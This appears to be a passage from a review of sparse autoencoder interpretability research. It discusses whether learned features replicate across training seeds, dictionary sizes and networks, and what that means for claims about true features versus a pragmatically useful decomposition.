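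No published study appears to have carried out the whole test, but some have done parts of it. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends distributed alignment search to pairs of networks. The method learns a transformation for each network so that researchers can move the contents of a causally effective subspace from one to the other. This would cover the first two steps, but exchanging a whole subspace doesn't show which axes inside it the networks use.

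Neeraj and Sarkar come close to testing this in another way. They grouped latents by the jet property each latent tracked best, then removed one whole group at a time, using three SAE seeds and three SAE settings. Removing the latents for jet mass lowered the network's accuracy by 0.039 to 0.091 in every case. Removing random groups of the same size and similar total activity lowered it by 0.005 to 0.017 on average.

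Among the groups whose effects replicated, at most 15 per cent of the latents had directions that closely matched any in the corresponding group from another seed. The groups' subspaces still overlapped more than those of random groups, except in one case where the groups filled almost the whole space. But Neeraj and Sarkar used a single network and didn't fit axes within the subspaces, so we can't tell from their experiment whether separate networks share such axes.

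The search for a causally effective subspace needs a random-network control as well. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested whether Pythia-410M follows a proposed algorithm for tracking which of two names should come next in a sentence. Using nonlinear maps between the algorithm and the activations, it usually found a perfect fit, even in networks with random weights. On names not used to fit the map, the map failed for the random network but still fitted the trained one perfectly. A linear map also worked reasonably well on the trained network. Without such checks, a flexible search could find "corresponding" subspaces in several networks that don't perform the computation.

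### A useful decomposition or the true features?

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters, partly because they want different things from SAEs. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the most ambitious hope, which it calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model, and these directions are enough to explain any mechanism usefully. With a complete list of them, researchers might be able to verify that a model never lies.

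Paulo and Belrose think their results count against this hope. They recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete and universal list of what the model uses. Their point about completeness doesn't depend on whether the shared latents are special. If an SAE trained with a second seed has interpretable latents that the first one missed, then the absence of a latent for lying in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying.

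Song and colleagues argue, mostly for practical reasons, that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Two SAE designs can reconstruct activations equally well but differ in how reproducible their features are. Teams also share SAEs and their feature descriptions across projects, and the results of a study that removes or amplifies a feature may depend on peculiarities of one training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, makes the same recommendation.

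This requirement is compatible with a pragmatic view. Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still give plausible but false explanations. The disagreement is over whether low consistency reflects a lack of true features or poor training. Song and colleagues take their consistency score of 0.80 as evidence that better choices can achieve high consistency.

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for true features. They assume that every activation is an exact sparse combination of well-separated atomic directions and extend the uniqueness theorem described earlier. They prove that any smaller dictionary of well-separated directions would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to contain every atomic direction should still recover the most common ones.

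If the second result is right, many directions in a small SAE should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at a cosine threshold of 0.7, in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. This is hard to explain if SAEs of different widths each divide the activations in their own way. It also supports the existence of true features more than the work on GPT-2 by Leask and colleagues would suggest, though Peng and colleagues studied models that produce one vector for a whole text.

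But their theory doesn't make every direction unique. Suppose that the feature "dog" is active only when "animal" is, with strengths s_dog and s_animal and directions d and a. For any positive number λ,

s_animal a + s_dog d = (s_animal + λ s_dog) a + s_dog (d − λa)

Both sides describe the same activation with the same number of active features, each active on the same inputs. Only the direction for "dog" differs. On the left it includes everything about dogs that "animal" leaves out, and on the right it also compensates for the extra strength given to "animal". Sparsity can therefore determine when a feature is active without determining its direction. Many features in language form hierarchies like this.

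Claims about single features also depend on the threshold researchers choose for counting a feature as recovered. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features, using three seeds. At a standard threshold, 55 per cent of the features counted as recovered with some seeds but not with others. But the average similarity between the true features and their best matches changed by at most 0.0054.

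How much reproducibility a study needs depends on its claim. If researchers show that adding a particular vector makes a model more polite, the result holds even if no other SAE would have found that vector. But to claim that the model has a distinct feature for politeness, they need to show that another SAE would find it too, and that the model uses that direction differently from its neighbours in the same subspace. Song and colleagues accept that a one-off applied study may have better uses for its compute than training a second SAE, but they ask for the missing check to be listed as a limitation.
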